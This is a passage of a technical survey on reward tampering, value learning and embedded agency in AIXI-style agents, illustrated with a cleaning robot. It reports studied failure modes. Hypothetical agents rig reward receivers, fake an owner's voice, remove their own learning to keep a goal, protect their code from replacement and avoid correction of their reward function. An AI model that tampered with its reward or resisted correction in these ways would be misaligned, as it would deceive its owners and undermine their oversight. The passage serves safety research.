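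He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search was this:

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
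| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But the example is easy because the goal is at a place the agent can recognise by sight. If the goal had been the third of the four cells, the same map would give the new third cell a utility of about 0.5 and the fourth a utility of 1. An owner who cared about the third cell might not agree with those values.

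The method compares only structure, because the new model has no state names to match. This limits what it can recover. Suppose "dust removed" and "dust ground fine" lead to the same pictures and respond to the robot's actions in mirror-image ways. A map that swaps the two then fits exactly as well as the correct one. The method can therefore fail in exactly the cases where an owner would want a goal defined over the world rather than over percepts.

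De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, it is too slow for large ones, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change. The designer has to provide the first model, the goal and the measure of fit. For AIXI, she would also need a version that handles every kind of program.

Soares suggests that the machine might re-examine what its training labels referred to. If it infers a better model that explains all its observations, it could attach the old labels to the new description of the same things and conclude that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms. He suspects that this requires a better understanding of models with several levels, since people usually think about a floor as a floor and not as atoms. He considers the approach promising but says that formalising it will require new ideas.

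### Learning which goal to have

All these designs assume that somebody already knows the goal and has to express it. Dewey's value learners begin without that knowledge. In *Learning What to Value* the designer gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule P(U | h) for how probable each one is after a given history. The post *Value learners & wireheading* explains how such an agent chooses. It weights each possible future by the chance of bringing it about, and scores it with the mix of utility functions that would be probable if that future came to pass. For a policy π, this gives the value

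$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, \pi) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h')\; U(h')$$

where h is the history so far and h′ is a complete history that continues it.

The agent has a reason to find out what people want. Suppose a robot's owner wants either the kitchen or the bathroom cleaned, and the robot considers both equally probable. Cleaning succeeds nine times out of ten. If the robot picks a room without asking, it has a 0.45 chance of successfully cleaning the one she wants. If it asks first and cleans the room she names, the chance rises to 0.9.

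The designer no longer has to write the goal, but she has to write the rule for evidence, and a careless rule lets the robot manipulate the evidence. Suppose the rule says that whenever the robot hears the owner's voice saying "rest today", all the weight goes to a function that gives 1 for resting. The robot can satisfy this rule exactly by playing a recording of the owner's voice. It can then stay on the charger and score 1, which is better than 0.9.

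Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, traces this to a difference between learning facts and learning values. An agent learning values already has some, and they affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process. He reports that the problem has a full solution for agents with probability distributions over utility functions. The underlying requirement is that the agent must not be able to expect its own actions to shift its beliefs about the right goal in any particular direction. Ordinary Bayesian learning about a fixed fact meets this requirement automatically, but a hand-written P(U | h) may not, and the rule about the recording clearly doesn't.

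Dewey's inner sum is also a single fixed function of the history, so a value learner is formally an agent with a utility function over histories. Its advantage is that the designer can write down that what a person tells the agent is evidence of what she wants. For many tasks, this is easier than writing down what she wants, though the rule still has to exclude recordings, threats and flattery.

### Reward as evidence

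Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter made one version of this idea precise in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their agent still receives a reward from its owner, but it treats the reward as evidence about a utility function over states of the world and tries to maximise that function.

In their model, the agent takes a single action, which leads to a state s. The owner's true utility function determines the reward she sends. A delusion function, which is itself part of the state, may alter this number before the agent receives r. The agent has two sets of beliefs:

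- B predicts what will happen, including what number the receiver will report in each state, tampered with or not.
- C gives each possible utility function a probability, and from these one can calculate C(r | s), the probability that an honest owner would send r in state s.

The value of an action is then

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\; C(u \mid s, r)$$

Treating reward as evidence about the utility function is not enough by itself. After the agent receives r in state s, only utility functions with u(s) = r remain possible, so the expected utility is r. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

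#### A check on the agent's own predictions

The remedy is to let the agent take an action only if, in every state that could result, B and C give the same probability to every reward. In other words, the agent must expect the receiver to report what an honest owner would send.

Everitt and Hutter use chess for their numerical example, but the same numbers work for a vase. The robot assigns a probability of 2/3 to the owner liking her vase and 1/3 to her secretly hating it. Breaking the vase is worth −1 if she likes it and 1 if she hates it. Leaving it alone is worth 0 either way.

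| Action | Probability that the receiver reports 1 | Probability that an honest owner would send 1 | Value | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Break the vase | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | Yes |
| Break it and fix the receiver at 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | No |

Without the restriction, the robot breaks the vase and rigs the receiver to report 1. It then takes the 1 as proof that the owner hated the vase, so it counts the breakage as a success. The restriction rules out this action, so the robot leaves the vase alone.

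For permitted actions, the formula for the value reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} u(s)\; C(u)$$

The agent no longer optimises the reward. It optimises the state according to what it currently believes about the owner's wishes, and it cannot expect its choice of action to shift those beliefs. It can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where you find out whether there is any when you look, not when you decide to look.

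They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, ten possible utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which a delusion fixed the reward at 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only honest states. The simulation confirms that the calculation works, but it is far too small to show much about an agent that has to learn its world.

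#### What remains for the designer

The main attraction of the proposal is that the designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering or find the delusion function inside the agent's model. She does have to provide the prior C over utility functions and make it agree with B in every honest state. Everitt and Hutter show that if the set of utility functions is finite, the designer can work out C from B's predictions in a few states known to be honest. In the simulation, two well-chosen states were enough.

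The utility functions still score states, so the designer needs a description of states in which the owner's wishes make sense. AIXI's programs share no such description, and Everitt and Hutter list Soares's ontology problem as an open question.

The set of functions could also include one that values the receiver's reading itself. This function fits every reward the agent gets, genuine or faked, so no evidence counts against it. It is Cohen's sensor hypothesis recast as a hypothesis about what the owner wants. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent with such a function would tamper directly, so Hibbard's argument needs a utility function that ignores the state of the delusion box. They think the weight of such functions may be small enough not to matter, but they don't prove it.

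The check is both strict and incomplete. It forbids an action if B gives a reward a probability of 0.334 and C gives it 0.333, so an agent with approximate beliefs might have no permitted actions. But if the owner were equally likely to love or hate the vase, a device that swapped 1 and −1 would leave both probabilities at one half and pass the check. The robot would have no motive to install the device, but if it did so by accident, it would learn the opposite of what the owner wanted.

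The theorem also covers only one action and one reward. For a longer life, Everitt and Hutter reject an obvious extension, updating C after every reward and maximising the latest version, because the agent would then have a different goal at each step and a reason to stop its later selves from learning. Soares describes the same danger in a machine that values mechanical dolls. If it foresees that more training would lower its rating of the dolls, it may remove its own learning system while it still values them.

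### When does an agent have a reason to tamper?

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021), Everitt, Hutter and two colleagues at DeepMind, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, set out a general way to answer this question. They separate two things that an agent might tamper with. One is the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, together with any feedback that people use to correct it. The other is the information that goes into that function, which is what an agent tampers with when it uses a delusion box.

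They use a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the agent's decisions, the reward it is trying to maximise and everything else that matters, with arrows showing what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that thing to the reward. If something, such as an observation, can affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

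This rule explains the earlier result about faked pictures in a few words:

| Goal | How the picture affects the score | Reason to alter the picture |
|---|---|---|
| As many clean pictures as possible | Directly | To show clean floors |
| A clean floor | Only through what the robot does next | To see more clearly |

A robot with the second goal might wipe its lens, but it has no reason to cover the lens. Dewey's value learner may or may not have a reason to manipulate its percepts, depending on its rule for evidence. If the rule responds to the owner's recorded voice, the sound directly affects the final score, so the robot has a reason to produce that sound.

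The running example in the analysis is a grid in which an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses it for pushing rocks there. In one variant, the agent is supposed to learn whether its user wants rocks or diamonds, but it may earn more reward by changing its own reward function and then avoiding correction. The known defence is to have the agent judge every future by its present reward function, a rule one of Heinisch's commenters proposed in 2012. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the right combination of design principles can remove the motive for both kinds of tampering, however capable the agent becomes.

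If the diagram has no path, the motive is absent, but a path doesn't prove that the motive is present, because the effect it allows may never occur. The proof also depends on the diagram being correct. If the designer forgets an arrow, perhaps because she did not realise that the robot's behaviour affects her mood and so her ratings, the proof doesn't apply to the real situation.

Everitt and colleagues also start from a given set of states. They suggest that for a robot vacuum cleaner, these might be the positions of the dirt and of the objects in its way. That is a sensible choice for an engineer, but it settles in advance the question that AIXI's programs leave open. Their analysis also excludes "gaming" of a reward function, in which an agent exploits a badly written goal without tampering with how it is measured. The mechanical dolls would be an example of gaming.

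### Can anyone write such a function by hand?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that the goal can be defined over the world the agent infers. He argues that fixed-goal designs like AIXI implicitly assume a utility oracle, a built-in function that can score any state of the world correctly. His example is a machine meant to maximise the number of paperclips in the far future.

If the utility function takes observations as its input, its designers have to know what sensor readings success would produce. The machine would also place no value on paperclips it wasn't observing, so it might spend its time looking at paperclips instead of making more. Adding a sensor could break the function. A function defined over the machine's internal model of the world would still count unobserved paperclips, but it breaks when the machine changes how it represents things. To write it in advance, the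 designers would also have to understand the internal representations of a mind far more capable than their own.

Millidge concludes that for complex goals in complex environments, the agent will have to learn its utility function from examples. He says he can't prove this, and he makes an exception for games such as chess and Go, where the rules fix the possible states and the goal. His objection to using observations as the utility function's input is weaker for AIXI, which remembers everything it has seen. A utility function over whole histories could keep counting a paperclip after the camera has turned away. His objection to using internal representations applies in full to Mennen's and Hibbard's proposals.

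A learned function has its own weakness, because planning selects for its errors. Suppose the function misjudges one plan in a thousand. A robot that compares a million plans will encounter about a thousand misjudged ones, and the highest-scoring plan may well be one the function badly overrates. Millidge describes the planner as an adversary of the learned function. He also thinks the damage is limited, because a planner that exploits random errors will tend to act incoherently rather than pursue a consistent alien goal. That may be true of scattered errors, but a systematic one, such as rating posters of clean floors as clean floors, would give the robot a coherent plan.

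Soares raises a related problem with the training examples. If all the examples of happiness are happy people, the simplest generalisation may include dolls that look happy, and nobody may think to add a doll with a low rating. A safe learner would have to notice which features its examples leave open and ask about them in a sensible order. Soares imagines a machine that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and asks whether brains matter only long after its programmers have lost interest.

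Millidge is more hopeful than this might suggest. If the agent learns its goal with the same methods it uses to learn about the world, he expects the two to generalise about equally well, and people could correct a learned goal after deployment by supplying better data. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers a different reason for hope, arguing that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so a machine could infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. A robot that learned that the owner worries about her child's lungs could work out that she would object to fine dust, even if she had never mentioned dust and no camera had shown it. According to the paper, the widespread use of simple utility functions has hidden this structure. Such inferences would help with cases that the examples leave out, but the robot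 would still have to identify the lungs and the dust in its own model of the world.

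## What goes wrong when the agent is part of the world and can die?

AIXI's formula assumes that percepts will keep arriving and that the agent will keep choosing its actions by the same rule. Neither is guaranteed for an agent that is part of its world. A burst pipe could cut the cleaning robot off from its camera, and a falling anvil could crush its processor. AIXI can give such an ending a value, but the value depends on how we interpret the probability that the mixture ξ leaves unassigned and on where zero lies on the owner's dial, neither of which has much to do with the accident.

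### What the formula assumes

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons without suspecting that the game is simulating him. Nothing that happens in the game can change how he decides which button to press.

The maxima in AIXI's formula express the same assumption. When the robot evaluates a plan, it assumes that it will also pick the best action in every later cycle. Suppose the plan takes the robot under a dripping pipe, and water in its processor would make it turn left forever. Unless the programs in the mixture account for the water in some way, the robot evaluates the plan as if it could still choose the best actions after the water gets in.

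An agent whose goal is defined over percepts is especially vulnerable to a broken input channel. If the cable to the camera and the receiver snaps, AIXI loses its only source of reward, even though the floor is as clean as before. A robot that values a clean floor would lose only information.

### The anvil objection

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argue that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction, because its programs describe only what lies outside the agent. Such an agent would treat its own processor as one more object in the world. In MIRI's long-standing example, it might drop an anvil on the processor to see what happens, and expect to receive a percept afterwards.

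Defenders reply that AIXI does not need a concept of its processor, because it only has to predict percepts and can learn which acts precede bad ones. If light knocks blur the robot's camera and lower its reward, and harder knocks lower it more, the short programs that fit this history will predict something worse from an anvil. The owner can also turn her dial to 0 whenever the robot touches the anvil.

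The claim that AIXI cannot represent its destruction is too strong. The mixture contains programs that print a black picture and a reward of 0 forever once the anvil has fallen, whatever actions they read. It also contains programs that, after the water damage, read "forward" and move the simulated robot to the left. These programs describe death and loss of control adequately as far as percepts go.

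However, AIXI may have no reason to give much weight to programs in which the anvil is fatal. Suppose the robot has never suffered a knock, earns 0.9 per cycle and has 100 cycles left. In some of its programs the anvil is fatal, and in the rest it somehow raises the reward to 1 per cycle. Leaving the anvil alone earns 90. If the robot assigns probability p to the anvil being fatal, dropping it has an expected reward of 100 × (1 − p), so the robot drops it whenever p is below 10 per cent. Before the first knock, p depends largely on program lengths, which in turn depend on the choice of universal machine. The reply therefore works for harm that comes in degrees or with a warning, but not for harm that is sudden and complete.

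### The probability that no percept comes

As in Solomonoff's method, some programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing, so the probabilities that ξ gives to the next percept may add up to less than 1. One cannot simply remove these programs, because no algorithm can tell in every case which ones will go on printing. After history h and action a, the shortfall is

$$L(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid ha)$$

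and its name is the semimeasure loss. Suppose three programs remain when the robot considers dropping the anvil. One, with a posterior weight of 0.7, predicts a loud bang. Another, with a weight of 0.2, predicts a black picture. The last, with a weight of 0.1, prints nothing more. The loss is then 0.1.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They define death as the environment returning no percept. The policy then has nothing to respond to, so there is no next action. The definition doesn't refer to bodies or processors, and it can represent any sequence of death probabilities.

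They compare it with a more familiar way to model death, in which the agent enters a state it can never leave and receives the same percept forever. They prove that every policy has the same value under both definitions if the reward in that percept is 0. Each cycle in the death state adds its probability times 0 to the value, which leaves the same sum as for an environment that simply stops. AIXI therefore acts as if death gave a reward of 0 forever, although its definition does not assign death a reward.

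This result holds for the recursive form of the value, which weights each reward by the agent's chance of living to receive it. AIXI's one-line formula instead adds up only futures that reach the last cycle, m. If a program prints 98 good rewards and then stops two cycles before m, none of the 98 count. Leike and Hutter proved that the two forms are not equivalent when the probabilities assigned to the next percept can sum to less than one.

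### Where zero lies on the dial

In most of reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan gains the same amount. This is no longer true when a plan can end the agent's life, because an agent that dies sooner receives the constant fewer times.

Suppose the robot has ten cycles left and can either clean or drive off the balcony, which would destroy it at once. Its owner is fairly pleased with its work and sets her dial at nine tenths of the full range.

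| Range of the dial | Reward per cycle of cleaning | Value of cleaning | Value of the balcony | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0 | Clean |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | Clean |
| −1 to 0 | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | Balcony |

With the middle range, the robot would also choose the balcony if it expected less than half marks from then on.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death if no reward is negative and some action has a positive value. They also prove that if every reward is negative, AIμ takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one exists. Ring and Orseau's reward agent protected its code for a similar reason, because its replacement would have set the reward to 0.

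Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest a safety device based on this. An agent given negative rewards would destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself further. Other proposed tripwires rely on a condition that the agent must not violate, and a clever agent may find a way around it, whereas this agent would want to trigger the device. Martin and colleagues add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its life is a significant design problem.

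Reward tampering could also defeat the suggestion. On a dial from −1 to 0, the highest reward is 0, the same as the value of death. If the robot can fix its receiver at 0 for the rest of its life, it has no reason to prefer the balcony. The owner would have to keep even the highest possible reading below zero and be sure that tampering could not produce a number outside her range.

### What survival teaches

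AIμ knows how dangerous its world is, but AIXI has to find out, and it cannot learn from its own death. Suppose the stairs at the edge of the landing give the robot a 5 per cent chance of destruction each time it crosses. One program describes this risk correctly. Another predicts the same percepts but contains no risk. Each time the robot crosses safely, the correct program has given the resulting percept a probability of 0.95 and the other a probability of 1. If the two began with equal weights, the ratio between them after n crossings is

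$$\frac{w(\text{risky})}{w(\text{safe})} = 0.95^{\,n}$$

After 20 crossings the ratio is about 0.36, and after 100 it is about 0.006. Fewer than one robot in a hundred would get that far, but any that did would be over 99 per cent sure of the safe program, if these were the only two programs.

Martin and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The ratio of AIXI's belief in the true, risky program to its belief in the safe counterpart never rises, and it falls every time the agent survives a real danger. The agent's estimate of the probability of death tends to zero for the actions it takes, however dangerous they are. They call this an observation selection effect, because death is the only event that would favour the risky program, and a dead agent can't observe it.

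The proof covers only the actions the agent takes. If the agent never drives off the balcony, a program in which the fall is fatal and one in which it is harmless predict the same percepts, so their relative weights don't change. AIXI may therefore become certain that it will live forever while still believing that it could kill itself.

This limits the reply to the anvil objection. The robot can learn from knocks that hurt, but a danger that leaves no trace until it kills looks safer each time the robot escapes it. Other robots' accidents are better evidence. If the robot sees one of twenty others fall while crossing the landing, the fall is part of its percepts, and the program that allows for falls gains weight like any other that predicts correctly.

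### The missing probability as ignorance

A program can stop printing because it is stuck in a loop, which may have nothing to do with the robot's safety. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* says its authors know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. The paper proposes interpreting the loss as ignorance instead, meaning that the history continues but the agent has no idea how.

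Such an agent has a set of probability distributions over its future, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. It chooses between plans by valuing each one under the least favourable distribution in the set. In practice, whenever a program stops, the calculation continues the history with the lowest rewards on the agent's list of possible rewards. The mathematical tool for this is the Choquet integral, which extends expected value to non-additive probabilities.

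If the lowest possible reward is 0, a missing reward counts as 0, which gives the same result as death. The two readings differ when 0 is not a possible reward, and the paper's "perilous" environment shows how.

#### Two brushes

Suppose the owner's dial has only two settings, 1 and 2. The soft brush always earns 1. The power brush earns 2, but each time the robot switches it on, there is a 50% chance of a short circuit that permanently shuts the robot down before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t is weighted by 2<sup>−t</sup>. These weights add up to 1, so always using the soft brush is worth exactly 1.

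If the robot always uses the power brush, the chance that it receives the reward of cycle t is also 2<sup>−t</sup>. When missing rewards count as 0, the value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 2 \cdot 2^{-t} = 2 \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 4^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

When missing rewards count as 1, the lowest setting on the dial, it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\left[\,2 \cdot 2^{-t} + 1 \cdot (1 - 2^{-t})\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \left(2^{-t} + 4^{-t}\right) = \frac{4}{3}$$

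| Cycle | Weight | Chance that the reward arrives | Expected reward, missing counts as 0 | Expected reward, missing counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| All, weighted | 1 | | 2/3 | 4/3 |

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the soft brush a value of 1 and the power brush a value of 2/3 if the loss is read as death. It notes that the power brush's value is higher than 2/3 under the worst continuation. That value is 4/3, which also exceeds 1, so a robot that assumes the worst continuation uses the power brush, while one that reads the loss as death uses the soft brush.

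Oddly, the pessimistic rule leads to the reckless choice, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per cycle, which is all the soft brush ever gives. Under this rule, the power brush can't do worse than the soft brush. If the owner added a 0 setting to her dial, the worst continuation would give 0 and the power brush would be worth 2/3 again, even if she never used it.

Another option is normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the next percept so that they add up to 1. The power brush would then be worth 2, because the calculation would ignore every future in which the robot burns out. AIXI's learning leads to the same result, because each time the robot survives the power brush, the program with the short circuit loses half its weight relative to the one without.

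#### Choosing between the readings

The worst-continuation reading does have one clear advantage over the death reading, because the position of zero doesn't matter. If the owner subtracts 1 from every setting of her dial, the rewards in the worst continuation also fall by 1, so every plan loses the same amount. On a dial from −1 to 0, driving off the balcony with ten cycles left would count as −10, so the robot would prefer cleaning, which would count as −1.

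The paper argues that a program can approximate the worst-continuation value from below for suitable utility functions, but cannot in general do so for the value under the death reading when rewards can be negative.

Neither advantage shows that it is right to assume the worst continuation. The paper concedes that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and suggests looking for a better-founded way to normalise. On a dial that includes 0, the robot would also tend to avoid any action after which many of its programs get stuck, whether or not the action is dangerous. The death reading at least gives the right answer in the case of the two brushes, where the missing probability is the chance of a short circuit. In AIXI's mixture, some of the missing probability may come from programs that describe a fatal event and some from programs that merely fail, and the number L does not distinguish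 between them.

### Predicting one's own actions

Both readings still treat the agent's decisions as coming from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to change this, which they call joint AIXI. The programs in its mixture print the whole history instead of only the percepts, so they must also predict the robot's actions.

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose two programs have equal weight. In the first, brushing earns a reward of 1 and the robot brushes in 80 per cent of cycles. In the second, brushing earns nothing and the robot brushes in 20 per cent of cycles. AIXI keeps the weights equal when it considers brushing, so it expects a reward of 0.5. Joint AIXI updates the weights as if it had seen the robot brush, which raises the first program's weight to 0.8, so it expects 0.8. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory because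 it judges an action by what the action would be evidence for, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the action would cause.

#### A world that copies the action

Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a trivial environment. Suppose the robot has two actions, 0 and 1, sees nothing, and always receives a reward equal to its action. AIXI learns this pattern quickly, because the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct rewards never falls below the weight of the program that copies each action to the reward.

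Wyeth and Hutter show that for joint AIXI, this product tends to zero on some sequence of actions. On that sequence, the probability the robot gives to the next correct reward does not converge to 1, however many times it has seen its reward match its action. They derive this from a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence.

The problem comes from letting actions change the programs' weights. Suppose one program predicts every reward perfectly but gives each action a probability of 0.5. A rival gives the actions a probability of 0.6 and the rewards a probability of 0.9. Each cycle multiplies the first program's weight by 0.5 and the rival's by 0.54, so the rival gains weight relative to the first although it predicts rewards less well. In a case this simple, the mixture also contains a program that combines the rival's action probabilities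 with the correct rule for rewards, and this program gains weight relative to both. The theorem shows that for some action sequences, no program in the mixture corrects the problem.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture in which the programs still predict actions but only percepts change their weights. It gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture does, so it does learn to predict the copied rewards.

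Normalisation also lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. It is an open question whether this also works for stochastic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. The missing probability thus affects what this agent can learn as well as how it values death.

The result is about the worst possible actions. Joint AIXI's own decisions come from a calculation that no program in its mixture can carry out, so it isn't guaranteed to predict them well. The proof therefore treats them as if an adversary had chosen them. No computer could generate the harmful sequence, whereas in the copying world joint AIXI would presumably output 1 repeatedly to collect reward, which any universal predictor learns to predict. Nobody has shown whether joint AIXI behaves well in ordinary environments when it chooses its own actions.

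### Worlds that contain other agents

Something similar goes wrong when two AIXI robots share a flat. Each is part of the other's environment. AIXI's mixture contains only environments that a computer could generate, but no computer can generate AIXI's actions. Neither robot therefore has a correct hypothesis about the other, and the usual convergence theorems do not apply.

The reflective oracle that AIQI needs can solve this problem too. It answers questions about machines that may themselves consult it, and it can avoid contradictions by answering at random. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal chances. The machine then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to give either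 answer in that case.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of MIRI used such an oracle to define reflective AIXI. Its mixture contains every environment that a machine with the oracle can generate, including those with other reflective AIXI agents. Researchers later found an oracle that a program can approximate ever more closely, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI is therefore arguably more approximable than AIXI itself. They consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents. But they think it is seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation, which leaves it unclear how such an agent would handle improving itself.

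Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues introduced in 2023, is also uncertain about its own policy. It has one mixture of possible environments and another of possible policies, and uses the second to predict how it will act later. Given those predictions, it looks only one step ahead and picks the action with the highest value. Its behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions, including that its mixture of policies contains its own actual policy. Showing that suitable mixtures exist required the reflective oracle.

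*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does not count either agent as truly embedded. Self-AIXI models itself separately from the world, so it cannot learn about one from the other. The paper, from a group at Google that includes Hutter, replaces both models with a single mixture of "universes", which are programs that generate the actions and percepts together, as in joint AIXI. Unlike in joint AIXI, the mixture uses a reflective oracle or a related device, so it contains the universe in which the agent lives.

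#### Two robots and one charger

The single mixture lets an agent learn about others from its own choices. Suppose two robots from the same factory have one charger between them, and each must decide whether to share or hog it. If both share, each gets a reward of 0.6. If both hog, each gets 0.2. If only one hogs, it gets 0.9 and the other gets nothing.

A robot that treats the other robot's decision as independent of its own will always hog, since hogging is worth more whatever the other does. If it instead assigns probability p to the other robot making the same choice, sharing is worth 0.6p and hogging is worth 0.2p + 0.9(1 − p). Sharing is then better if p exceeds about 69 per cent.

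*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that a prior that prefers short programs favours this kind of belief. If each robot's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated policies take about 2,000 bits, but two copies of the same policy take little more than 1,000. The paper proves that, for any universal machine, such a prior always links the agent's policy to its environment to some extent. This does not mean p is high for any particular pair of robots.

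Predicting its own actions also creates a new problem for an agent. If the robot is certain that it will never drive off the balcony, the probability of what would happen if it did is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The paper therefore requires the mixture to give every action a nonzero probability after every history.

Dogmatic beliefs can also be worse for an embedded agent. Leike and Hutter's spinning robot expected the environment to punish it if it stopped. An embedded robot can believe that stopping would be evidence that it lives in a low-reward universe. The paper proves that, for any deterministic policy and any deterministic environment, some belief of this kind makes the policy optimal.

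### Changed beliefs and changed goals

Joint AIXI, reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and the agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* differ from AIXI in what they believe or how they plan with those beliefs, but they have the same goal, which is to maximize the expected sum of rewards in their percepts. If one of these robots found a delusion box that let it set its reward to 1, knowing that it was part of the flat would give it no reason to clean the floor instead. That knowledge might only help it predict how other robots would react.

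The anvil problem also remains. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves out the possibility that the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy, and lists safe self-modification as an open question. The theory treats the agent as part of the universe to be predicted, but excludes the possibility that the universe damages it.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes an embedded agent with a different goal. In the paper, the agent is a small machine that the environment simulates. The example environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. These simple rules can simulate any computer, so a patch of the grid can contain an agent with its memory,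 inputs and outputs.

Such an agent is always smaller than its world. Its goal is "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. A robot that stares at random noise scores badly because the past does not help it predict the noise. So does a robot in a dark cupboard, because there is nothing complex to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and design the goal so that an agent that stops learning scores lower than it could.

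This changes the goal, but interactivity still depends on the agent's own inputs and outputs rather than on the state of the world. Two flats that produced the same inputs and outputs would score the same, even if one was dirtier. The agent also keeps some of AIXI's protection from its surroundings. To prove that the agent interacts with its surroundings like an ordinary learning agent, Lewandowski and colleagues assume that the surroundings can affect its memory only through its inputs. In the Game of Life, a stray pattern that drifted into the memory without passing through the inputs would violate this assumption.

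Orseau and Ring removed this protection in their 2012 paper *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. In the most extreme of the several degrees of embedding they consider, the agent is a string of bits on the environment's tape. The environment computes the agent's decisions and can rewrite those bits at any time. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem embedded agents face, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. The agent's reward would also be bits on the tape, so anything that could write to the tape could change the reward, the rule for maximising it, or both.
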